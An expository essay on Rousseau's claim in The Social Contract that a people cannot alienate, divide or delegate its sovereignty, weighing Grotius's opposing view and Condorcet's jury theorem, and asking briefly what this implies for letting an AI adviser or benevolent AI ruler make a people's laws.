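# Rousseau's thesis that sovereignty cannot be given away or represented, and what it implies for handing decisions to AI

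## Rousseau's theory of the state and its terms

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) was a philosopher from the city-state of Geneva. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he argued that a state has a right to its members' obedience only where the people makes its own laws, and that a people can neither give its lawmaking power to a ruler nor leave it to elected deputies. The thesis now comes up in discussions of AI because AI systems can decide individual cases, draft rules and estimate what a population wants, which used to require an official, a legal draftsman or an assembly. If Rousseau is right, a people may hand over some of this work and take it back when it likes, but it cannot hand over the making of its laws and remain a people.

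### Geneva and the book

Geneva had been independent since the sixteenth century. *The formation of a "citizen of Geneva"* (Rosenblatt, 2009) recounts that on 25 May 1536 all its citizens met in a General Council to accept the Reformation. Geneva therefore had a precedent for a whole people deciding in person, but by 1700 little of the practice remained. According to *The introduction of the vote by ballot in the General Council*, a history of the city's elections around 1707, only the citizens and burghers, about a third of the adult men, had political rights. The General Council was officially sovereign, and at elections the first of the four syndics, the chief magistrates, addressed the voters as sovereign lords. But the Council seldom drew more than a thousand voters, and between 1584 and 1707 it did little except elect magistrates and vote each November on the price of wine. A Small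 Council of twenty-five held the real power. It drew up the list of eight candidates from which the citizens chose the syndics, and they usually chose the first four.

Rousseau inherited his Genevan citizenship from his father, a watchmaker who belonged to the minority of residents who held it. He lost it when he converted to Catholicism in 1728 and regained it when he returned to Calvinism in 1754, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*. On the first page of *The Social Contract* he calls himself "born a citizen of a free State, and a member of the Sovereign". Geneva condemned the book within the year, and he renounced his citizenship in May 1763.

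Whatmore argues in *A lover of peace more than liberty* that Rousseau thought Geneva's reformers too democratic and told them to accept the existing constitution, because a revolt would end in civil war and France would then crush it. On this reading, the reformers' enemies were wrong to call *The Social Contract* a manifesto for them. In the book Rousseau offers a test of legitimacy, and he was pessimistic about how many states could pass it. G. D. H. Cole writes in the introduction to his English translation that Rousseau's question is one of right, which no fact about how states actually arose could settle.

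### The social compact

*The Social Contract* has four books, and Rousseau sets out the compact in Book I, chapter 6 (I.6). By then he has argued that nobody has authority over others by nature, and that force can make people comply without giving them any duty to do so. He concludes that authority must come from agreement.

Rousseau imagines people who can no longer survive by their own individual strength. Since they cannot create new strength, they can only combine what they have. But a man's strength and liberty are his chief means of staying alive, and pledging them to others may leave him worse off. So he looks for an association that protects each member's person and goods with the force of all, and in which "each, while uniting himself with all, may still obey himself alone".

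His solution has a single clause, which requires every member to make a "total alienation" of himself and all his rights to the whole community. In I.4 he explains that to alienate is to give or to sell. Such a transfer at first seems the opposite of what he was looking for, so his argument depends on the reasons he gives for it.

Rousseau argues first from equality. Since everyone gives everything, the conditions are the same for all, and no one has a motive to make them harsh. Second, if members kept some rights, no judge would stand above both a member and the public to settle disputes about those rights. Each member would judge his own case and would soon ask to judge the rest of his cases too, so the state of nature, in which people live under no common authority, would continue. Finally, Rousseau argues that someone who gives himself to all gives himself to nobody in particular. He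 acquires the same right over every other member that he grants over himself, and he gains the common force to protect what he has.

Rousseau can hold that each person alienates himself to the community, and also that the community cannot alienate itself to anyone, because the community includes the person who gives himself to it. In the shortest version of the compact, all the members put their persons and powers "under the supreme direction of the general will", roughly the will of the citizens as a body, aimed at their common interest. In return, the group receives each of them "as an indivisible part of the whole". The agreement must be unanimous, because majority voting is itself a convention that people have to adopt before it can bind a minority (I.5). Rousseau thinks people everywhere accept these terms tacitly, even if no one has ever recited them, and that each person regains his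 natural liberty if the compact is broken.

Critics have long objected that a community with a claim on everything is likely to become a tyranny. Rousseau replies in II.4 that each member gives up only the part of his powers, goods and liberty that matters to the community, but this helps less than it should because he makes the community the sole judge of what matters. Cole, who defends the reply, concedes that many critics find it unsatisfactory. I.7 troubles readers even more, because Rousseau writes there that the whole body will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that such a person "will be forced to be free". His reason is that the compulsion protects each citizen against "all personal dependence", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly finds in the passage a notion of freedom as not being subject, like a slave or a serf, to another person's will.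 On that reading the phrase is less sinister than it sounds, but it reassures only if the community's commands really do differ in kind from one person's orders to another, and Rousseau's definition of law has to establish that they do.

### Sovereign, State, citizen, subject

The compact turns a crowd of individuals into what Rousseau calls a public person, a body with a will of its own and as many members as the assembly has votes. Older writers called such a body a city, and he calls it a republic or body politic. Its members call it the Sovereign when it is active, the State when it is passive, and a Power when they compare it with other bodies of the same kind. The members are collectively the people, and individually both citizens, because they share in the sovereign power, and subjects, because they are under the laws.

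Suppose a town votes that every able-bodied adult must take a turn guarding the walls. During the vote, the townspeople together are the Sovereign, and each acts as a citizen. When one of them stands watch, he is a subject carrying out a rule he helped to make. Rousseau says in I.7 that each person is bound in both capacities, to the other individuals as a member of the Sovereign and to the Sovereign as a member of the State. "Sovereign" here does not mean a monarch. A king can at most head the government, the body that carries out the laws under a commission the Sovereign can withdraw.

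"Citizen" is also a strict term. In a note to I.6 Rousseau complains that the French use it as a compliment when it names a right, and that people confuse a town with a city, when "houses make a town, but citizens a city". He mentions without apparent discomfort that only two of the four or five orders of men living in Geneva made up the republic. He also left women out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his women are under the authority of the state but have no voice in forming the general will, an inconsistency that Mary Wollstonecraft noticed not long after his death. His own text makes the exclusion hard to defend. In a note to II.2 he allows that a general will need not be unanimous, but insists that every vote must count, since "any exclusion is a breach of generality". People who are subjects without being citizens obey somebody else's will, which the compact was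 supposed to end.

### Law and decree

In the chapter *Law* (II.6), Rousseau defines law much more narrowly than most people, who would call any standing command of a legitimate authority a law. For him, a law exists when "the whole people decrees for the whole people". It must be general in both its source and its object, which means that everyone takes part in making it and that it deals with subjects as a group and with actions in the abstract, never with a named person or a single deed.

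The requirement that the general will come from all follows fairly directly from the compact, but the requirement that it apply to all needs an argument. Rousseau argues that if a decision concerns one particular man who is outside the State, the people's will is foreign to him and so is not general in relation to him. If he belongs to the State, the decision sets him on one side and everybody else on the other. Everybody else is the whole minus a part, which is no longer the whole, so there are now two unequal parties and the larger is imposing its will on the smaller. In II.4 he makes the same point in terms of fairness. When people vote on a rule that will bind them too, each thinks of himself while voting for all, a check that disappears when they vote on someone else's case.

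For Rousseau, a law cannot make decisions about a particular person or case. It may create privileges, but it cannot name the people who receive them. It may divide citizens into classes and set the qualifications for each, but it cannot say who belongs to which. It may even establish a hereditary monarchy, but it cannot choose the king or name the royal family. Such decisions are decrees, which belong to government.

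A command is therefore not law if one man gives it on his own authority, however wise or general it is, or if the entire people gives it about a particular matter. Rousseau knew readers would find this strange, but he says that when the assembly of ancient Athens appointed or dismissed leaders, or voted honours or penalties for individuals, the Athenians were acting as a magistrate and no longer as Sovereign.

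Rousseau therefore calls any State governed by laws in his sense a "republic," whatever its form of administration. A monarchy can be a republic if the king merely carries out laws that the people have made.

Generality gives less protection than Rousseau suggests, at least on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reasoning works only when citizens live in broadly similar circumstances. If they differ widely in wealth, occupation or culture, the same rule can be trivial for one household and ruinous for another, and a voter who imagines its effect on himself learns little about its effect on others. Rousseau also says in II.4 that every act of the Sovereign binds or favours all citizens equally, which is in some tension with II.6, where he allows the law to set up classes and privileges. A majority that knew who would meet the qualifications could target other citizens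 with a rule written in general terms.

### The thesis

Rousseau's thesis is that a people cannot alienate its sovereignty (II.1), divide it (II.2) or exercise it through representatives (III.15). He introduces the second and third claims with the same words, "for the same reason as makes it inalienable", so he evidently regards all three as consequences of one idea.

Rousseau treats sovereignty as a kind of willing. In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable* (II.1) he defines it as "nothing less than the exercise of the general will". The word "exercise" would have been politically charged in Geneva, where patricians distinguished between enjoying sovereignty and exercising it, and where the General Council had the first without much of the second. By Rousseau's definition, a people that has stopped exercising its sovereignty no longer has any to enjoy. This leads to the first part of his thesis,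 that no people can give or sell its sovereignty to a ruler, although writers such as the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had said that it could.

In II.2, Rousseau argues that sovereignty is indivisible because a will belongs either to the whole people or to only a part of it. When the whole people declares its will, it makes law. The will of a part is a particular will, and can produce at most a decree. Political theorists had divided sovereignty by subject, into legislative and executive power, or into rights of taxation, justice and war. Rousseau compares them to the conjurors of Japan, who were said to cut a child to pieces before an audience, throw the pieces into the air and bring the child down alive. He thinks these theorists mistake things that only follow from sovereignty for parts of it. For example, he classes declaring war as a decree, because it applies the law to one case.

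This does not commit Rousseau to putting all power in the same hands. In III.16 he wants the executive kept separate from the legislature, since otherwise no one could tell what was law and what was not. Officials may hold as many different offices as convenience requires, provided that none of them claims part of the supreme authority as his own. His argument is short because it relies largely on defining sovereignty as only the making of general rules. Someone who thinks of sovereignty as the power to make the gravest decisions, including war, will see no reason to accept that definition and will still find sovereignty in several places at once.

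The third part concerns deputies. Rousseau writes in III.15 that will "does not admit of representation" and that the people's deputies are "merely its stewards". They may prepare and propose measures, but a measure becomes law only when the people itself has ratified it by vote.

Rousseau writes in II.1 that "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will." Power here means the force that puts a law into effect. Rousseau lets others exercise it, and says in III.15 that in the executive the people "both can and should be represented". A tax collector can act for the people because the law has already settled who owes what. Deciding who owes what is an act of will, and for that the people must be present. John T. Scott notes that Tuck, writing in 2016, saw Rousseau's theory that sovereignty necessarily rests with the people as a decisive turning point in modern political thought. The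 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, counts his rejection of representation among the features of his politics that later thinkers have found least persuasive.

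## What the general will is

Rousseau defines sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, so his claim that a people cannot hand over its sovereignty depends on what he means by the general will. He never defines it in one place, but chapters II.3, II.4, IV.1 and IV.2 of *The Social Contract* together describe it as the will of the citizens as a body, which comes from all of them, applies to all of them and aims at their common interest.

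In II.4 Rousseau writes that what makes a will general is "less the number of voters than the common interest uniting them". In IV.1 he places the general will inside the individual. A man who sells his vote has not destroyed the general will in himself, because apart from the bribe he still wants the public good for his own sake. In IV.2 Rousseau says that an assembly finds the general will "by counting votes".

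Rousseau therefore uses "general will" to mean an interest, a disposition in each citizen and the result of a vote. Cole, who admired the theory, thought that Rousseau was probably never clear about the idea himself. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (Canon, 2022) argues more charitably that he had three related ideas: a group's implicit will to promote its members' good, each citizen's personal will toward the common good, and the will that an assembly declares by voting.

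### A vote on a well

In II.3, Rousseau uses arithmetic to distinguish the general will from the will of all. The will of all is the sum of what individuals want for themselves. Some of these wishes work against each other, and he writes that once "the pluses and minuses that cancel" have been removed, what is left is the general will, "the sum of the differences". He gives no example, but Canon offers one about citizens who must pay for a turnpike, and a smaller case of the same kind can be worked through with numbers.

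Suppose five citizens live in a village without a well. Digging one would take 100 hours of work and save each of them 30 hours of carrying water. If they share the digging equally, each works 20 hours and saves a net 10 hours. But each would rather be excused, which would spare that person 20 hours of digging and add 5 hours for each of the other four.

If we add up all five wishes, every citizen gains 20 hours from his own exemption and loses 5 from each of the other four, so these pluses and minuses cancel. This leaves only the wish that all five share, for a well that everyone helps to dig. Voting gives the same result as long as nobody makes a deal, because each exemption loses by four votes to one and the well with equal shares passes unanimously.

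In this village, the will of all is the five wishes to be excused, which cannot all be granted because nobody would be left to dig the well. What a majority wants can also differ from the general will. If three citizens agree beforehand to excuse one another, their motion passes by three votes to two. Each of the three gains 30 hours, and the two who dig lose 20 each. The village still gains 50 hours in total, as it did with equal shares, so the two plans are equal if we only add up gains and losses. Rousseau would prefer equal shares, because he denies in II.4 that the Sovereign may lay heavier charges on one subject than on another.

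The general will also differs from the public good. In Cole's account, the general will requires the community both to do what is best for it and to have willed doing so. Suppose the owner of the only spades orders all five to dig equal shares, without asking them. They get the same well on the same terms, but they have not willed it.

Even a unanimous vote proves little about the general will. Rousseau thinks that the general will and the will of all coincide in a healthy state, but he also notes in IV.2 that people vote unanimously when they are afraid. Under the emperor Otho, the Roman senators all cursed his rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius came to power, he could not know what each of them had said.

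The arithmetic works in the village because the five citizens are alike. If two of them lived beside a stream and had no use for a well, equal shares would make them work 20 hours for nothing, and cancelling would not reveal a plan that all five wanted. The village would need a different law, perhaps one that charged people for the water they drew. Cole therefore thinks Rousseau pushed the democratic argument too far when he assumed that selfish votes would always cancel out. Canon reads the passage only as a model of what citizens have in common, because no citizen knows enough to do the sum and no voting rule would reliably do it for them.

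### Information, factions and communication

According to II.3, the people's decision would always be good if the citizens had adequate information and "no communication one with another" when they deliberated. Rousseau asks for information because he thinks a people can mean well and still be wrong. In the village, five citizens who wrongly believed the ground was dry would vote down a well they all needed.

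Rousseau distrusts factions because a faction has a will of its own, which is general for its members and particular for everyone else. Once factions form, there are only as many votes as there are associations, and if one outweighs all the rest, as the three friends did, there is no longer a general will. He would prefer no "partial society" at all, and praises Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, for achieving this. Failing that, he wants many factions of equal strength. He does not object to disagreement itself, and says in a note to II.3 that people would barely notice their common interest if they had no differing interests to set against it.

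The ban on communication is harder to interpret, but its likeliest target is the kind of bargain the three friends made. Taken literally, it would rule out debate, and Rousseau does say in IV.2 that long debates are a sign of decline. David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron both resist this reading in the exchange *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989). Estlund observes that Rousseau says the result would be right if the citizens did not communicate, which does not make silence a requirement. Waldron adds that the next sentence is about intrigue and factions, and that Rousseau would have had little reason to gather the people in one place if he thought discussion dangerous or unimportant. Canon points to the later *Letters Written from the Mountain*, in which Rousseau distinguishes weighing a proposal, giving an opinion with reasons, and voting.

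### Votes as evidence

Rousseau writes in IV.2 that citizens voting on a law are asked whether it conforms to the general will, "which is their will", and not exactly whether they approve of it. A citizen who loses the vote therefore learns that he was mistaken about the general will. If his opinion had won, he would have got the opposite of what he really willed and would not have been free. To many readers, this has sounded like a licence for tyranny. Cole objects that losing a vote proves a citizen mistaken only if the other voters were thinking of the general interest. Rousseau partly concedes this when he adds that his argument presupposes a majority that still has "all the qualities of the general will".

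If a voter can be mistaken, there must be something for him to be mistaken about. This supports the fact reading, on which the general will is a fact about the citizens' common interest that votes help to discover. In Joshua Cohen's version, as Hatch (2024) describes it in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, citizens have a general will when they share a conception of their common good, know that they share it, and put it ahead of their private interests where the two conflict. This is more than a bare fact about interests, but it does not depend on any vote, so Cohen treats direct lawmaking by the people as a way to keep sovereignty stable and not as part of what sovereignty is. Hatch groups Cohen with Frederick Neuhouser, who in *Freedom, Dependence, and the General Will* (1993) regards the general will as both an embodiment of the citizens' freedom and a precondition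 of it.

The fact reading has a mathematical ally in the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two answers, one right and one wrong. Each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

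where the sum covers every way for more than half the voters to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the voters' small advantage over a coin toss becomes less and less likely to be swamped by chance.

Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, argued that Condorcet and Rousseau share three assumptions: a common good exists, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and when they vote sincerely on what it is, the assembly's verdict is the most reliable guide to it. This makes the losing voter's position less strange, because if he is right 60% of the time and the assembly is right 98% of the time, he has good reason to change his mind.

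The strength of this reason depends on the margin. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a vote of 51 to 50 among such voters gives only a 60% chance that the majority is right, while a vote of 56 to 45 gives about 99%. These figures support Rousseau's rule in IV.2 that graver questions should require something closer to unanimity, although he does not defend it that way.

The theorem also offers an explanation of Rousseau's hostility to factions, since people who vote as a bloc contribute fewer independent judgments. Grofman and Feld, replying in the 1989 exchange, calculate that nine voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 73% of the time. If five of them first take a majority vote among themselves and then vote as a bloc, the figure falls to 68%, a modest loss. Estlund identifies a worse problem, which is that members of a faction vote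 on what benefits the faction. The theorem gives no reason to expect the truth about the common interest from people who are not trying to judge it.

Condorcet's jury theorem also works in reverse. If voters are right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. Condorcet knew that voters who share a prejudice can do worse than chance, and he warned that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people. Waldron doubts that Rousseau was any more hopeful, since Rousseau calls the people a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it (II.6). Discussion might help, and Waldron argues that it need not undermine voters' independence, because a voter who is convinced by someone's argument is still judging for himself, unlike one who copies someone else's vote.

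Another difficulty comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking while also meeting a few conditions that look reasonable. The theorem is best known as a problem for voting, but Estlund points out that it applies equally to a common interest derived from individual interests. He suggests that some sets of interests may be too opposed to belong to one political community, in which case a theory of the common good need not cover them. Rousseau similarly says in II.1 that no society could exist without some point on which all its members' interests agree. But Estlund's suggestion still requires an account of how opposed interests can be within one community, and he does not attempt to give one.

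### Votes as acts of will

On the will reading, the general will exists only in the citizens' own act of willing. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* takes a strong form of this view, on which the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not just strong evidence of it. The jury theorem then does not apply, because no right answer exists before the vote. This strong form fits the words "found by counting votes" imperfectly, and it is hard to reconcile with II.3, where Rousseau says that the people's deliberations are not always correct.

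*Desire, Decision and Faculty* compares Patrick Riley's view of the general will with Gopal Sreenivasan's. For Riley, the general will is the will a person has as a citizen when thinking of the common good. It is therefore an act of will that a person could perform alone and before any vote. Sreenivasan finds this account too simple, because it is unrealistic to suppose that a majority always intends to promote the common good. He defines the general will more cautiously as "the constrained deliberative decision of the community".

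Sreenivasan's constraints are that the subject must be perfectly general, the decision must apply equally to everyone, all citizens must take part, and all must think for themselves. Hatch objects that a vote could meet all four and still miss the common good, as Sreenivasan admits. Rousseau also insists in IV.1 that the general will survives even when voting has become thoroughly corrupt, which would be odd if it were just a properly conducted vote.

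But accounts based on the common good cannot explain why everyone has to vote. Hatch imagines a couple who agree on what is good for them both. One of them replaces the television for the sake of that shared good, but without telling the other. The purchase may be sensible, but they did not decide on it together. Hatch concludes that a will needs both an aim and a way of deciding how to pursue it. The general will is a capacity that citizens share, and none of them can exercise it alone, just as no single judge on a supreme court can decide a case. Scott also stresses the "will" in general will, though he traces it chiefly to the passions through which people come to identify with a community.

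The history of the text favours some version of the will reading, at least for *The Social Contract*. Canon shows that Rousseau did not require an assembly in the *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755). Leaders could be sure of following the general will simply by being just, and even the whole human race, which could never meet, had a general will. By 1762 he had dropped both claims. The Geneva Manuscript, an earlier draft of *The Social Contract*, says that the general will is always right but that one must know how to consult it properly. In the published book, Rousseau replaced the second half of that sentence with a remark that the judgment guiding the general will is not always enlightened. The draft suggests a standard that a wise ruler might consult on the people's behalf, whereas the published version leaves the judgment to the people, who may get it wrong.

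The fact reading is still right that a vote can miss the common interest. The well would be good for the village even if the villagers voted against it, but that benefit would not make building it their law.

### An adviser that is right 99% of the time

If an adviser, human or machine, judged the common interest correctly 99% of the time, it would make about half as many mistakes as the assembly of 101, which is right about 98% of the time. If the general will is only a fact, the citizens could then do without the vote. Proposals to compute the general will from data fit this reading best.

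Even so, the citizens might contribute something. Estlund and colleagues cite a proof that the best way to combine independent judgments is to weight each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Under that rule, the adviser should count for about as much as 11 voters, and the group should overrule it whenever at least 57 of the 101 disagree. An assembly of 201 would be right about 99.8% of the time and could ignore the adviser. But if the average citizen were right only 40% of the time, the best course would be to cancel the vote. The people's place in lawmaking would then depend on measurements of their accuracy.

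Nobody has such measurements, and it is unclear how anyone could get them. Knowing that an adviser is right 99% of the time requires checking its answers. Rousseau writes in II.7 that nobody can be sure a particular will agrees with the general will until the people have voted freely on it. If the check is a vote, the adviser's record shows how well it predicts votes, and citizens still have to vote.

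If the general will must be willed, even a perfect adviser could not choose for the citizens. It could only tell them what they have reason to choose, and so supply the information Rousseau wants them to have. Cole writes that the general will demands "not only good government, but also self-government", and a people that always received excellent laws from an adviser would have only the first.

Self-government of this kind may not seem like much to a citizen with one vote among 101. Hatch concedes that someone who treats his vote as a small share of control has only a "shareholder's freedom". To see the outcome as his own, he must approach the vote as a musician approaches a duet, adjusting to the other player because he wants the whole piece to go well. Many voters do not think like this, and when they lose they may feel that they are just obeying other people. For them, the assembly has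 less advantage over a wise adviser than Rousseau supposed, though they can still try to persuade the others and vote to repeal the law.

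## Whether a people can give itself to a ruler

Before Rousseau, respected writers held that a people could permanently hand all its lawmaking to a ruler. *The Rights of War and Peace* (Grotius, 2005), first published in Latin in 1625, contains the version Rousseau set out to refute. In *Emile*, Rousseau ranked Grotius first among political theorists but in the same passage called him "a dishonest child". He suspected Grotius of seeking Louis XIII's favor, because Grotius was a refugee in France and dedicated the book to the king (II.2). Even if that suspicion was right, it would not refute the argument, which Grotius applied to governments of nobles as well as to kings.

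### Grotius's argument

In Book I, chapter 3, section 8, Grotius argues against the opinion that supreme power always belongs to the people, who may therefore restrain or punish a king who abuses it. He says that Hebrew and Roman law let a man make himself a slave to anyone he pleases, and he sees no reason why a people should not be equally free to submit to one or more persons and transfer the whole right of governing, without keeping any of it. He does not think the dangers of doing so settle the matter, since every form of government has some.

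The argument assumes that a person may give up his liberty and that a people may do with its liberty whatever a person may do with his.

Grotius thinks peoples often have good reasons to submit. The Campanians, in desperate need of help, surrendered their city, fields and temples to Rome. The Cappadocians, when the Romans offered them freedom, said they could not live without a king. Grotius also insists that the transfer can be final, and compares it to marriage, in which a woman may choose her husband but must always obey him afterward.

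Rousseau is unfair to Grotius in I.2, where he complains that Grotius denies that all power exists for the good of the governed and turns mankind into herds of cattle, each with a keeper who guards it in order to eat it. Grotius says that some power exists for the ruler's benefit, such as a master's over his slave, but he accepts that most civil governments exist for the good of their subjects. He denies only that this puts the subjects above the ruler. A guardian, he argues, has authority over his ward even though that authority exists for the ward's sake. A higher power can remove a guardian who behaves badly, but a sovereign has no one above him except God.

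### Owning sovereignty and having the use of it

Grotius thinks only some kings may do as they like with their kingdoms. In I.3.11 he distinguishes a thing from the way someone holds it. A person may own a field outright or hold it in usufruct, the right to use it and keep what it yields without owning it. Most kings, whether elected or hereditary, have only the usufruct of their sovereignty. A few own it, because they conquered the kingdom or because a people in danger submitted to them without conditions. These kings can give their kingdoms away or leave them by will. When King Attalus made the Roman people heir to his goods, the Romans counted his kingdom among those goods.

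Grotius answers the objection that free people are not goods to barter by saying that the new ruler acquires only the perpetual right to govern them (I.3.12). He argues that each subject keeps his personal liberty because he has no private master, although the people as a body has no civil liberty. Grotius also concedes that if a people freely set up a kingdom, nobody should presume that it meant to let the king transfer the kingdom to someone else (I.3.13).

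Jean Barbeyrac, the French Protestant scholar whose notes accompany the text, thought the distinction was circular. The kings who may dispose of their crowns are supposed to be the ones who own their kingdoms, but we can tell that a king owns his kingdom only by knowing that he may dispose of it.

The distinction makes little difference to Rousseau. A king with only the usufruct cannot sell the kingdom, but while he reigns he has all the sovereignty, leaving the people none. Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, traces the idea that sovereignty can change hands to Roman private law, and argues that Rousseau rejected the whole comparison with property. Someone who sells a field remains the same person, but in Rousseau's view a people that gives up its sovereignty stops being a people, because being sovereign is what made it one.

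### Rousseau's six replies

In I.4, Rousseau defines alienating as selling or giving. He therefore asks first what a people could get by selling itself, and then whether it could give itself for nothing. He makes his other arguments later in that chapter and in I.5.

1. The people gets nothing in exchange. A slave at least sells himself for his keep, but a king gets his own keep from his subjects. He may promise them civil peace, yet his wars, his greed and his ministers may cost them more than their own quarrels would. Peace is not enough in any case. Prisoners have it in dungeons, and the Greeks had it in the Cyclops' cave while they waited for him to eat them.
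2. A free gift of oneself is madness. Nobody in his right mind would give himself away for nothing, a whole people that did so would be a people of madmen, and "madness creates no right".
3. Parents cannot give away their children's liberty. A father may make arrangements for his children's welfare until they are old enough to judge, but he cannot give them away irrevocably. Each generation would have to be free to accept or reject the ruler, and his power would then no longer be arbitrary.
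4. Whoever renounces liberty renounces morality. A person whose will has no freedom left cannot act well or badly, and has given up the duties of a human being along with the rights.
5. A contract with absolute authority on one side and unlimited obedience on the other is void. A master who may demand everything from his slave can owe him nothing. The slave has no right to hold against him either, because everything the slave has, including his rights, belongs to the master.
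6. A people must already be a people before it can give itself. The gift is a public act and requires deliberation. If people vote on it, the majority can bind the minority only under an earlier agreement that was unanimous. A man who subdues scattered individuals one by one has slaves and not a people, and his empire falls apart when he dies.

In his arguments about morality and void contracts, Rousseau denies that a man may make himself a slave. His other four arguments are meant to hold even if a man may do so.

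### A ruler who provides for everyone

The kings in these chapters are greedy and warlike, so the replies should also be tested against a better ruler. Suppose he feeds and protects everyone, lives off his own estate and takes nothing from his subjects, and they promise to obey him for ever. Marcus Aurelius went some of the way. Grotius mentions that after emptying his treasury in a war, he sold his plate, his jewels and his wife's rich clothes rather than levy a new tax. An AI might come closer to being such a ruler than he did.

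The argument about exchange fails against this ruler, because his subjects get food and safety and give him no goods in return. It was already weak against Grotius's examples, since the Campanians surrendered to get protection. Rousseau's remark about dungeons still has some force, because a comfortable dungeon lacks liberty. But the argument about exchange does not explain why liberty is worth more than comfort.

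The charge of madness then fails too. In *On the Law of War and Peace*, an abridged translation of the same treatise, Grotius accepts that madmen cannot make binding promises (II.11.5), but he adds that a foolish promise can still bind (II.11.9). Trading self-government for a lifetime of food and safety may be foolish, though perhaps not for a starving people.

The ruler's generosity does not affect the argument about children, since a well-fed child has still agreed to nothing. Grotius could answer that people who do not yet exist have no rights to lose, as he says in a passage on abandoned claims to territory (II.4.10). But Rousseau is concerned with children after birth, whose liberty never belonged to their parents. A better answer comes from Grotius's comparison of a people to a river, which remains the same river while its water changes (II.9.3). On this view, a people might be bound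 by a promise after everyone who made it had died. States do honour old treaties and debts, and Rousseau's own compact has to bind people born long after it. Rousseau can reply that no law binds the people as a body, "not even the social contract itself" (I.7), so citizens who come of age under his compact can change what they inherit, while those under Grotius's compact inherit only a duty to obey. Adults could still give up their own liberty for life, but their gift would begin to lapse as soon as the next child came of age.

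Food and safety also cannot answer the argument about morality, because Rousseau says that nothing can compensate someone who renounces everything. If a subject had promised unlimited obedience and the ruler ordered him to force a neighbour out of her house, he could no longer ask whether the order was right. A kind ruler would never give that order, but then the subject would have avoided doing wrong because of the ruler's character rather than by his own choice.

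Grotius, however, does not ask for this kind of obedience. He accepts that nobody has to carry out a manifestly unjust command (I.3.9), and he leaves subjects free to run their private lives. He also says that anyone who makes a promise alienates "a certain portion of our liberty" (II.11.4), and nobody thinks that a hired labourer is no longer a moral agent. Rousseau's argument therefore rules out slavery and complete obedience, but not yet a ruler who takes over only lawmaking. To rule that out too, he needs his claim in I.8 that liberty is obedience to a law we prescribe to ourselves. He drops this claim at once, saying that the philosophical meaning of liberty is not his subject.

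The argument about void contracts holds up better. The ruler is generous but has no obligation to be, so his subjects would have no right to complain if he stopped the food tomorrow. If he promised to continue, somebody would have to judge whether he had kept his promise. If the people judge, their obedience is no longer unlimited, and if he judges, the promise hardly binds him. Grotius could still call the transfer a gift, which requires nothing in return. Rousseau answered that only a madman gives himself away, but giving oneself to a ruler this good no longer looks mad.

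Barbeyrac takes a middle position in his notes to Grotius. He agrees that a people which submits to a king no longer has the sovereign power, but he thinks it always keeps a tacit right to take that power back if the king uses it in a way plainly contrary to its purpose. The people could use this right against the kings Rousseau describes, but not against a ruler who provides for everyone. Such a ruler never abuses his power, so on Barbeyrac's view he could reign legitimately for life. Rousseau's disagreement with moderate defenders of monarchy is therefore clearest when the king is good.

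Rousseau's argument that a people must exist before it can give itself to a ruler does not depend on how the ruler behaves. If a ruler had won his subjects one at a time by feeding them, they would be grateful dependants who had never agreed on anything together, so if a hundred of them voted him absolute power, the vote would not bind ten who objected. But this proves less than Rousseau needs, because Grotius could accept that a compact creates the people and add that the people may afterwards give itself away. Rousseau tries to answer this in I.7, where he says that a body which exists only through the compact cannot bind itself to submit to another sovereign, because it would be destroying itself. In II.1 he adds that a will cannot bind itself for the future.

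### The objection from total alienation

Rousseau objects to total surrender, yet his own compact is a "total alienation" of each member to the community, and no fundamental law binds the Sovereign. A critic can say that he has just replaced Grotius's absolute king with an absolute assembly. If a man who renounces everything becomes a slave, it should not matter whether he surrenders to a king or an assembly.

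Rousseau thinks it does matter, because it settles who makes the decisions afterwards. In the village of five that needed a well, if the villagers give themselves to the owner of the only spades, each loses all say in the village's affairs and gains no say over the owner. If they give themselves to one another on equal terms, each loses the power to decide alone and gains one vote in five on what all of them must do. This is the "equivalent for everything he loses" that Rousseau promises in I.6. The contract is not void, because each villager has rights against the others as well as duties to them. No one has renounced morality either, since each still has to judge what the village should do.

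Urbinati describes Rousseau's compact as an act that constitutes a public body rather than one that alienates something. In Grotius's account, a people that submits to a king gives its rights to someone who already exists to receive them. Rousseau's compact has no such recipient, and its members create the public body and their legal equality within it by the same act.

Rousseau does not let members keep a few rights, because each would then judge his own case. University of Waterloo's *3.b.1. Total alienation*, a page of lecture notes, adds that a member who kept some rights could still dominate the others. If the owner of the spades joined the village but kept an absolute right to them, he could refuse to lend them until the others did as he wished. Rousseau wants the surrender of rights to be total partly so that nobody enters the community with this kind of hold over the rest.

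Equal terms give less protection if the village always divides the same way. If the same three villagers outvote the same two on every question, the two have in practice given themselves to three particular people. Rousseau can reply that any law the three pass must bind those three as well, but a rule in general terms can still be much harder on some people than on others. The two are still better off than subjects of an absolute ruler, because they can change the result by persuading just one of the three.

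In II.4 Rousseau seems to go back on the total alienation of I.6 by limiting it to what matters to the community, though he lets the Sovereign judge what that is. Cole denies that this is a contradiction. He thinks the State must have a legal right to intervene anywhere, but has a moral right to do so only where that is for the best. On this reading, II.4 describes how the Sovereign ought to use its power and gives nobody a right to resist it.

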